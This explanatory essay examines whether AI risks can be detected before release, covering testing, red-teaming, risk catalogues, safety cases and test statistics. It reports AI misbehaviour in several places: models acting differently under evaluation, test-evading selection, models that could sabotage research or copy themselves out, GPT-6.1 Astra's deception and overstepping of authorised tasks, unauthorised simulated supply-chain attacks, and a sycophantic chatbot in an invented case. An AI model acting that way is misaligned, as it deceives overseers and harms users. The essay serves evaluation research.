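# Do AI risks appear only in real-world use? The dispute over assessing and cataloguing risks before release

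## What the disagreement is about

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. Testers question the system, outside specialists try to make it fail, and managers use the results to decide whether to release it. Researchers disagree about how much this work can achieve. Some think a good laboratory can find most of the serious dangers before release. Others argue that the dangers depend on how many people use the system, what they do with it, and their state of mind, so nobody can know them until people use it. The answer affects whether laws and budgets direct legal duties and money to testing before release or to monitoring afterwards.

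Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that these models are difficult to evaluate partly because developers deliberately leave the range of uses open, so it is hard to say precisely what a test should measure.

In an invented case, a company tests a chatbot before release by sending it two thousand messages from imaginary people in distress. Every reply is kind and gives a helpline number, so the chatbot passes. Three months after release, a man who has stopped sleeping starts talking to it every night. He never writes anything like the test messages. He complains about his tablets, a little more each time, and the chatbot agrees with him. In the sixth week, it says that stopping the tablets is a sensible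 decision. He stops taking them and ends up in hospital.

Two engineers at the company could agree on every fact of this case and still disagree about whether testing could have revealed the risk before release. One might say that no laboratory could have foreseen this man. The other might say that the chatbot already had a habit of siding with its users, and that the tests were too short to bring it out.

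### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a property or situation that could lead to harm. In the invented case, the hazard is the chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it, which researchers call sycophancy. Harm is actual damage to people, organisations or society, in this case the man's illness. Risk is the possibility of harm, judged by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines risk in nearly the same words. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines risk by likelihood and severity, and notes that AI systems can also harm people who don't use them.

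The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, revised 2022) lists five common technical senses of the word. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers) or the cause of one (smoking is a health risk). It can also mean the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known. Some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from people using the word in different senses. A person who means the event will say that risk arises in use, where the event happens, and a person who means the cause can point to the trained model on the company's servers without contradicting the first.

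A little arithmetic shows how hazard and risk come apart. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100,000 conversations with distressed people. If a small trial produces 1,000 such conversations a week, the company should expect one dangerous answer in about two years. If the released product has a million such conversations a week, it should expect ten every week. The model is the same in both cases and so is its rate of failure. What has grown is the number of people exposed to it, and the expected harm grows with them. (The rate itself may also shift, because the public will not talk to the chatbot the way the people in the trial did.)

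### The life of a model

The work done before release takes months, and parts of it continue after release. Bengio and colleagues describe six stages, which often overlap. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and they typically alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Much of the testing therefore happens while the model is still changing.

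Developers build a model into a system by adding a chat window, filters, web access and other software. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The difference matters to testers because a filter may block a dangerous answer that the model alone would give, and web access may let the system do things that the model alone could not.

Deployment, or release, means making a system available to users outside the developer. Bengio and colleagues also use "deployment" for a developer's own use of a system, but calling that internal use is clearer, because it can begin long before release. They note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. A company's staff may therefore rely on a model for real work before outsiders have heard of it.

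Developers keep changing the system after release. They train it further on new material or connect it to new sources of information, so each update gives the public something slightly different from what the testers saw. Models with openly downloadable weights (the numbers that determine a model's answers) present a different problem, because a developer cannot recall them once others have copies.

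Pre-deployment assessment is everything that developers and outside experts do before release to find and judge a system's risks, including tests, expert review and threat analysis. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic observation of a released system's use, behaviour and effects. Either can reveal an incident, a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

### Three claims that people run together

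When someone says that AI risks "appear only in real-world use", the sentence can carry any of these claims:

- Harm happens only in use.
- Risk can be detected only in use.
- Risk exists only in use.

The claim that AI does harm only when it is used is close to a truism. A model stored on a disk injures nobody until a person acts on its answer or a machine carries out its command. "Use" has to include the developer's internal use and even its tests, since a model with access to real computers can do damage there too. Some wrongs also occur during training, such as when a developer takes copyrighted work without permission. With those qualifications, nearly everyone in the dispute can accept the claim.

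The history of the car airbag shows that people can detect some risks before a product's release but miss others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, before airbags came into mass use around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many body weights, including ones that represented infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design in response. Airbags in real cars still injured a considerable number of people, most of them lightly. Engineers then studied the accidents and made such injuries rarer and less severe. The entry uses this history to explain why manufacturers must keep monitoring a product after sale. The history supports that conclusion, but laboratory tests had already led engineers to change the design when hardly anyone was driving with airbags. Those early corrections count against the claim that risks can be detected only in real-world use.

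The weaker claim that laboratory tests miss some risks is much easier to defend. NIST takes this position, warning that measurements in a controlled environment can yield important insights but still differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Weidinger and colleagues likewise argue that early detection allows cheaper and more thorough remedies, but that many problems emerge only from complicated interactions at the point of use.

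The remaining claim, that risk exists only in use, is about which risks exist, regardless of what anyone knows. The encyclopedia's example is a person who wonders whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. Conversely, a venomous snake that no zoologist has described can still kill someone who picks it up.

There is some reason to tie risk to use. If the company locked its chatbot away and nobody ever ran it again, the hazard would remain, but the likelihood of harm would fall to almost nothing. A model's risk also has no definite size until someone specifies who will use it and for what. But likelihood concerns future events, so risk can exist before anyone uses the model. On the evening before release, with a million people about to sign up, harm is already possible and even probable, and the managers have to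 weigh that when they decide whether to go ahead. NIST's guidance allows for this by describing some risks as latent at one stage and liable to increase later.

The engineer who blames the short tests can consistently accept that the man came to harm only because he used the chatbot and still argue that the risk existed on the day the company chose to release it. She can add that simulated conversations lasting several weeks might have exposed the tendency. Her colleague can just as consistently agree that the risk existed before release but argue that no affordable test would have found it. He would need evidence about what tests can do, because the fact that the harm happened in use doesn't show that they could not have known about the risk.

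### How developers look for risks before release

Assessment can start without using the model, through threat modelling, in which analysts work out step by step how a harm could come about and what part the system would play in it. Tests come next. One type is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets developers compare models. A benchmark stops being useful once most models score near the top. The two thousand messages in the invented case were a kind of benchmark.

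Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model fail, and they can adapt their attacks to the particular system. What they find depends on who they are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can reach. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no faults does not show that the risk is low, since teams with little access or few resources frequently miss them.

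Specialists also distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. In a capability evaluation, testers push the model to perform a task, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software, and see whether it succeeds. In a propensity evaluation, they set up a situation and see what the model does without being pushed. Almost any chatbot can write an argument for giving up medication if a user asks for one, so the invented company would have learned very little from a capability evaluation. It needed to know how often the chatbot encourages users to give up medication when nobody asks it to. Capability evaluations matter more for help with weapons, because a malicious user will push as hard as he can, and the model's usual behavior offers no protection against that.

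Both kinds of test are less informative if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. This can happen through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is one cause of the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests before release indicate and what happens in real use. One way to narrow the gap is deployment simulation, in which a developer has an unreleased model respond to real past conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

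Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds in advance, with a consequence for reaching each one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or revised such a framework in 2025. A typical rule is that if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Tests often don't show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold, and several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. In the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, a "high" risk rules out release and a "critical" risk stops development, which makes sense only if a model can be too dangerous to keep building. Developers commonly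 publish their test results in a system card, which also describes the system's training and limits.

In the European Union, this routine is now part of a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure for the most advanced models. The provider identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider reduces them and starts again. Providers have to do this before release and again before a significant update. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists large training runs as occasions for it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to a model's whole life cycle, not just to its release.

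### What a risk catalogue is for

Nobody can test for everything, so a risk catalogue, a structured list of AI risks, helps testers choose what to test for. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, partly because researchers, officials and companies were using the same words for different problems. They sort the risks by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by seven areas of harm, including discrimination, privacy violations and misinformation.

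The timing labels on the repository's website, MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, refer to when a risk occurs, not when someone could have found it. The chatbot's bad advice would count as "post-deployment" even if a longer test had exposed the tendency a year earlier. A catalogue full of post-deployment entries is therefore not evidence that laboratory testing is useless.

Soroush Pour, who worked on the repository and runs a company that tests AI systems, explained its purpose in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. He argued that without a systematic list, "it's unclear what risks we should be looking for", and testers will miss risks they don't know about. The EU's Code includes the same step. ALLAI explains that companies draw up their list of risks from types the Code supplies, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights.

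A catalogue can also lead testers to overlook risks it omits. If the invented company's catalogue had an entry for instructions on self-harm but none for agreement with bad medical decisions, its testers would have written the same two thousand messages. Observation after release can reveal such omissions. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of computer code that works but is often misunderstood and misapplied by users. A developer who noticed this after release could add a test of whether people can read the code to the test of whether it runs.

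### Three positions

There are roughly three positions in this dispute. The first is that risks must be identified in the laboratory, because some harms are too serious or too hard to undo to wait for them to happen. The second is that only studying use reveals risk, because risk depends on users and circumstances that no test can reproduce. The third is that risk begins during training, testing and internal use, so release is the wrong dividing line. The first and third are compatible, and many people who write safety frameworks seem to hold both. The second is harder to combine with either, unless "use" includes what a developer's staff do with an unreleased model.

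## The arguments: does risk belong to the model or to its use?

People who locate risk in use often begin by observing that the same output can be harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They objected to the assumption, which they consider pervasive in the field, that engineers can find out whether a model is safe by examining the model. The argument goes roughly like this:

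1. Whether an output does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.
2. The model usually lacks that information, and a malicious user can make sure that it does.
3. A model therefore cannot refuse every harmful request without refusing many harmless ones.
4. So safety is not a property of the model, and with a few exceptions nobody can even ask a sensible safety question without specifying a context.

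In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with parts of this but replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or at the place of use. He thought choosing between them took skill, and he objected to blanket statements that ruled out either kind.

O'Keefe is discussing where to put the remedy, which is a separate question from where the risk comes from. But he is right that the conclusion goes further than the premises justify. If a model cannot tell what its users intend, its refusals will be an unreliable defence. Even so, its abilities may affect how much harm people can do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think abilities matter, since they want red-teamers to give early warning of what attackers will be able to do with the latest models.

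The argument supports the claim that risk exists only in use, but only in the mild sense that its size depends on the use. It doesn't support the claim that people can detect risk only in use, because a developer can specify a context before release and test for it.

Its scope is also narrower than the title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse. They exempt material that is objectionable whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also exempt people's overreliance on bad legal or medical advice. They think it makes sense to study models for that problem, and they cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election wrongly. The man who stopped taking his tablets relied too much on bad medical advice, so someone who accepts their whole argument can still blame the company's tests.

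### A phishing email and a pathogen

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive ones, using public information to tailor them to a particular person. Yet the text may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To prevent such emails, a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails, including marketing and other honest ones.

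The two men take the example further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker might have a model search social media for personal details, pick targets and draft the messages, then break into accounts with the passwords victims give away. No single request has to look suspicious, because only the attacker's program joins the steps together. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, in email scanners, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

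This is about as good a case as the context argument will get, and O'Keefe can accept it without contradicting his reply. Even here, though, the researchers learned through testing, without defrauding anyone, that models write convincing phishing emails.

Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about creating pathogens is already online. The difficult parts come later, when the attacker has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spread the result. Most of his questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology. A developer would have to make its model refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain that it never helped him.

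That is true of certainty, but a developer might settle for less. Let p be the share of a certain type of request that comes from malicious users, H the extra harm from helping one of them, and B the benefit of helping an honest user. Refusing that type of request makes sense when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, both for persuasive emails and for some narrow class of questions about pathogens. If a successful phishing email does 500 times as much harm as an honest email does good, the expected harm of writing the email is about half the expected benefit, so the model should write it. If helping a weapon-maker does a million times as much harm as an honest answer does good, the expected harm of answering is about a thousand times the expected benefit, so the model should refuse. The numbers are invented, but the right policy differs between the two cases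 even though the model knows equally little about its user's intentions in both.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning in a correction to their own post. They had originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that such images fit the rule, since the model lacks information about whether the person consented. They agreed, and added that many developers refuse all requests for nudes, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. The same reasoning seems to favour refusing some questions about pathogens, which is the kind of case O'Keefe's "sometimes" refers to.

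Much then depends on H, which must count only the harm beyond what the user could have done without the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk. Using a framework they had helped to develop, they judged it low for open models that search software for weaknesses and substantial for open models that produce fake intimate images. Their judgment on software was about the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about current ones. On biology, they criticised an OpenAI study of whether a language model gives people more access to dangerous information than the internet does. They liked the comparison with the internet but objected that the study left out the laboratory, reagents and equipment needed to make a weapon. Whether models help novices with the practical work can be tested before anyone attempts an attack, and researchers have since run a trial in a real laboratory to test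 it.

The two authors' views have changed somewhat since 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they give more credit to training models to refuse, which they say has reduced harmful and biased outputs and hinders casual attackers. They also extend their argument from misuse to models that act against the intentions of their developer or user. Here they again place the main defence outside the model, in better-protected infrastructure and human control over important decisions. They now say that both benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development, which is a broader claim than the post needed.

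### What tests of the model alone leave out

Long before there were chatbots, safety engineers insisted on assessing a product in the setting where people would use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who come from this tradition, call it "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and take great care over its control software. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. They call AI developers' safety work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety. Developers might test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, with little attention to any particular application.

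The downstream argument is that safeguards depend on hazards and hazards depend on the setting, so nobody can judge a system's risk apart from its setting. McDermid and colleagues apply this to test scores too. Engineers in their field may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to talk AI models out of their safety rules have succeeded tens of times in a hundred. They say that whether even that success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, which the developers' frameworks largely leave out.

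Engineers in the downstream tradition can still assess a product's risks before people use it. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. A regulator typically considers it before the product goes into service. The engineers describe the context in advance and assess the product against that description. Their practice supports the view that risk depends on use, but it counts against the view that only use can reveal risk.

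This method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because nobody can write the description. McDermid and colleagues recall a smaller version of the problem. A standard for cars lets engineers analyse a component without knowing what vehicle it will go into, and one of the three advised on a flat electric motor analysed this way. A manufacturer might put one in each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one in each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A chatbot with millions of users has far more possible uses than the motor had arrangements.

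McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work, though they present this as a research programme and don't claim to have a working method. Developers would identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and engineers would ask what each could do in a particular setting. For instance, a model often performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France, the engineers would ask whether German road signs differ in ways that matter. At the invented chatbot company, the developers might find that the model agrees with people more readily the longer they talk. The engineers would then ask how that affects a patient who dislikes his medicine.

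*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, two of which cover the context in which a system is used. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the system itself, including its outputs and training data. At the human interaction layer, they study its effects on the people who use it, and at the systemic layer, its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. With misinformation, a capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output clearly, and any damage to public trust depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking organisations.

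Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". For example, two companies might build products on the same model, which makes the same number of errors in both. One company sells to trained librarians and warns them about errors, while the other sells to schoolchildren and doesn't. The capability score would be identical for both products, so no one could tell from it which is more dangerous. Other effects show up only across a population. If everyone drafts essays with the same few models, writing may become more uniform, even though no single essay looks odd. A harm can also be too slight to notice in one user but still matter across millions.

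Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and that they can study overtrust in AI through controlled experiments with volunteers. For systemic effects, they suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, but accept that the direct impacts may remain unknown until after release. The claim that people can detect risk only in use is most plausible for these systemic effects. It is much less plausible for effects on individual users, which researchers had hardly tried to measure. In their 2025 paper, they report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. If few people have looked for a risk before release, their failure to find it doesn't show that it was undetectable.

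The same caution applies to some well-known failures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in its maker's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so during validation the tool was partly relying on doctors having already spotted the condition. They also mention an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. These cases do show, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, how hard it is to anticipate conditions of use, but longer test conversations would probably have exposed Bing's trouble, and a more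 careful check of the inputs might have caught the flaw in the sepsis tool.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, want evaluators to fill this gap by studying people. They separate first-order effects, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using AI, such as changes in people's behaviour or jobs. Benchmarks measure first-order effects but cannot show how people interpret an answer and act on it, which Schwartz and colleagues consider arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks. They recommend field tests in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers use a system in several sessions over days or weeks, under partly controlled conditions, while evaluators record what the volunteers do as well as what the system says.

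An evaluator can run such a test before release, so a call to study "real-world" effects isn't necessarily a call to release the model first. But these tests have practical limits. If one user in 10,000 resembles the man with the tablets, a field test with 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers has only about a 10% chance of including anyone like him. The company could recruit people like him, but only if someone thought to do so, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to exposing sleepless patients to a chatbot that could harm them. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that even results from thousands of people do not automatically support conclusions about democracy or the labour market.

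### Danger before release

All these arguments assume that the users who matter are the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 note from an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, challenges that assumption. It argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or running it privately, can endanger outsiders. Thieves may copy the model's weights, or an employee may secretly misuse the model for ideological reasons. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. A safety check just before release comes too late to prevent harms that occur earlier. METR adds that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens must take strict precautions long before any deployment.

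If "use" means use by the public, this argument contradicts the claim that risk exists only in use. Counting internal use as well would extend the claim to the rogue employee and the misbehaving model, but not to theft, because once training is finished, the weights are worth stealing even if the company never runs the model again. METR makes this point in terms of reversibility. A company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model and the risks of internal use by stopping it, but ending a training run does not remove the risk that someone will steal the resulting model. The milder claim that harm happens only in use still holds, because a stolen model hurts nobody until the thief runs it.

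An obvious reply is that misbehaving models were largely hypothetical when METR wrote, although the testing incidents of 2026 have since provided real cases. Theft was less speculative, and in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků cites Meta's LLaMA, which spread in a way the company had not intended.

METR still considers testing before release "likely a necessary measure", since it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to spread knowledge about weapons. It also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training, test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, protect the weights, and tell the public what precautions they are taking.

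Rick Korzekwa had made a related case two years earlier in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He objects to policies that treat AI like a car or a toaster, where a company builds the product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits a car, because faulty brakes threaten the public only once the car is on the road. He thinks it fails for advanced AI, because a system might get out of its test environment and because evaluators cannot yet reliably predict its later behaviour from how it behaves in tests.

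One of Korzekwa's examples comes from a simulation of evolution. A researcher wanted to stop his digital organisms from reproducing faster, so he paused the program at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in an isolated environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and to stop reproducing there. The example shows that selection can produce behaviour that defeats a test, even in very simple programs with no understanding. Finding out how often today's AI models do something similar requires experiments on those models. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for consumer products may be useful as part of a wider policy.

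Supporters of studying use share his premise that tests are unreliable, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that if laboratory tests cannot reveal the danger, researchers should study the released system. Korzekwa instead wants policy to cover development, because he thinks the risk to the public begins there, not at release. In the Centre for Future Generations article, Janků goes further. He expects some dangerous abilities to emerge only after release, partly because outsiders modify models, and he notes that researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. He therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build at all. The unreliability of tests is not enough to settle which of these policies is best. Whether people could undo the damage after discovering it matters much more.

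### Waiting for harm

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Weidinger and colleagues cite him in their 2025 paper to support assessment before release.

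They also give a history of car safety that fits the dilemma fairly well. The industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, and the response was driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept increasing, and attention turned to seat belts and car design. The United States passed its main vehicle safety law in 1966, after the number of cars had grown about tenfold.

The second half of the dilemma doesn't always hold. Weidinger and colleagues also give the example of a heart inflammation that some people developed after a COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors and patients reported cases to a public database, and the authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Although the authorities learned of the problem late, they could still correct the advice quickly. AI products also vary in how easily companies can correct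 them after release. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Users may also have come to depend on the behaviour the company wants to remove.

Waiting to see what happens is therefore a better policy for some harms than for others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a product has a serious defect that will cost the public £1 million a week, and that a laboratory test would catch the defect only 30% of the time. If the company would notice the harm after three weeks and could stop it, the test saves on average

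0.01 × 0.3 × £3 million = £9,000.

Now suppose that the company would notice just as quickly but nobody could stop the harm, which would continue for a thousand weeks. The same test saves

0.01 × 0.3 × £1 billion = £3 million.

The defect is no more likely in the second case and the test is no better, but observation after release is much less valuable because the company can do nothing with what it learns. Observation helps even less with some harms, since the first occurrence might be the only one. If people could detect such a risk only in use, that would be a reason for more caution about release, and hardly a reason to rely on monitoring.

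The irreversibility argument has two weak points. First, it includes the harm a test prevents but leaves out the harm from false alarms. Delaying a useful medical system can also lead to deaths, which are just as irreversible. Second, it depends on the probability of the defect. If that is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the saving in the second case falls from £3 million to £300. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

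The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and go on functioning. Drawing on work by Marchant and Stevens, it argues that approaches that depend on knowing the risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI, because the risks are so hard to ascertain in advance. Resilience still requires action before harm occurs, and the essay calls on governments to protect institutions such as the free press, build technical expertise, fund research on risks, require companies to report harmful events, and protect whistleblowers. It argues that these policies would help however AI turns out. It also recommends guarding against biological attacks at the points where attackers have to buy materials, since that also stops attackers who don't use chatbots.

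They are more cautious about a further group of measures, which includes releasing models openly. Open release would spread defensive tools and prevent dependence on a few companies, but they acknowledge that it could also make superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, harder to control if anyone built it. Open release is also among the hardest decisions to reverse, so it fits poorly with a policy of adapting as one learns.

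Resilience is a convincing answer to phishing and many other harms from which people recover, but a weaker one to a harm that would leave nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals is speculative, in the sense that the true risk may be zero and research could help to settle it. They add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly flawed system would fail early. Korzekwa would presumably answer that good conduct in minor tasks is just another test, which a system could pass without being safe. The disagreement is about how far behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another, which researchers can investigate with unreleased models.

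## Laboratory tests: what they find and what a clean result proves

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. The company had built the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to describe its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users about its work.

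According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the new model had improved on its predecessor's "laziness", the habit of slacking when a task gets difficult. This improvement may be connected to the model's faults, since a model that persists is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper report that broke the story did not identify those evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how the testers measured the difference or how large it was.

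This case counts against the claim that people can detect risk only in public use, because OpenAI found the tendency before the public had the model. But OpenAI acted on the warning, so nobody will find out how much harm this version would have done in ChatGPT.

Outside testers have also found dangerous behaviour in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave several OpenAI models simulated cyber tasks. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, was more likely than two older models to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so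 the figures describe the model and not the product the public uses. The simulation also made such an attack possible, and most people who use a chatbot never put it in that position. The comparison between the models is therefore more informative than the 29.2% figure.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a less obvious remedy when the model lies or does things nobody assigned to it, because the user has not asked for anything it should refuse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the developer might instead disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

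### Why one failure proves more than many passes

Steph Batalis, who writes about AI and biology, recommends reading a safety test as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). In one of her examples, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, and the evidence is that treated cells contain less of it. The cells could also contain less because they are breaking the protein down faster.

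The invented chatbot company measured its model's replies to two thousand messages because it wanted to claim that the chatbot was safe for people in distress. A single dangerous reply would have disproved that claim, but the test could not prove it even if every reply was kind, because the claim also covers messages nobody sent. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in *How we measure alignment*. The company says it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on observations in narrower settings and has to ask how well they carry over to unfamiliar ones.

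Tests of ability have the same asymmetry. A model that breaks into a practice computer has shown it can break into that computer, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or too few attempts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an older post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of whether a Google DeepMind model could do AI research. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the same model scored about 0.72.

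A simple calculation shows why attempts matter so much. Suppose a model completes a task in 15% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

A criminal who can check whether an attack has worked can keep trying, so what matters to him is the 80% success rate over repeated attempts. A company that reports only the first attempt would publish a score of 15% and might call the ability weak. The forum post also criticises Meta for concluding that its tests ruled out dangerous cyber abilities in one of its models. The model did lack them, but the post argues that the tests could not have shown this.

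A failure in a test can mislead as well. The scoring may be wrong, or the scene may be so artificial that the model treats it as a game. Even when the failure is genuine, testers can infer little from it about how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use. But a failure gives them much more to investigate than a clean result does. They can read the record, repeat the test and change one detail at a time to see what caused the behaviour.

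### How much a clean run rules out

Some faults escape a test simply because they are rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response once in every 100,000, and testers send it 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the same mix that the public will send. The chance that each response is fine is 0.99999, so the chance that the testers see at least one fault is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a model gives a dangerous response once in every 100,000, testers who check 10,000 responses before release have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the released model then gives 10 million responses at the same rate, the company should expect about 100 dangerous ones.

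The testers can still say something useful about a run without failures. Call the true failure rate p and the number of independent trials n. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

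p ≈ 3/n.

If a model has zero failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

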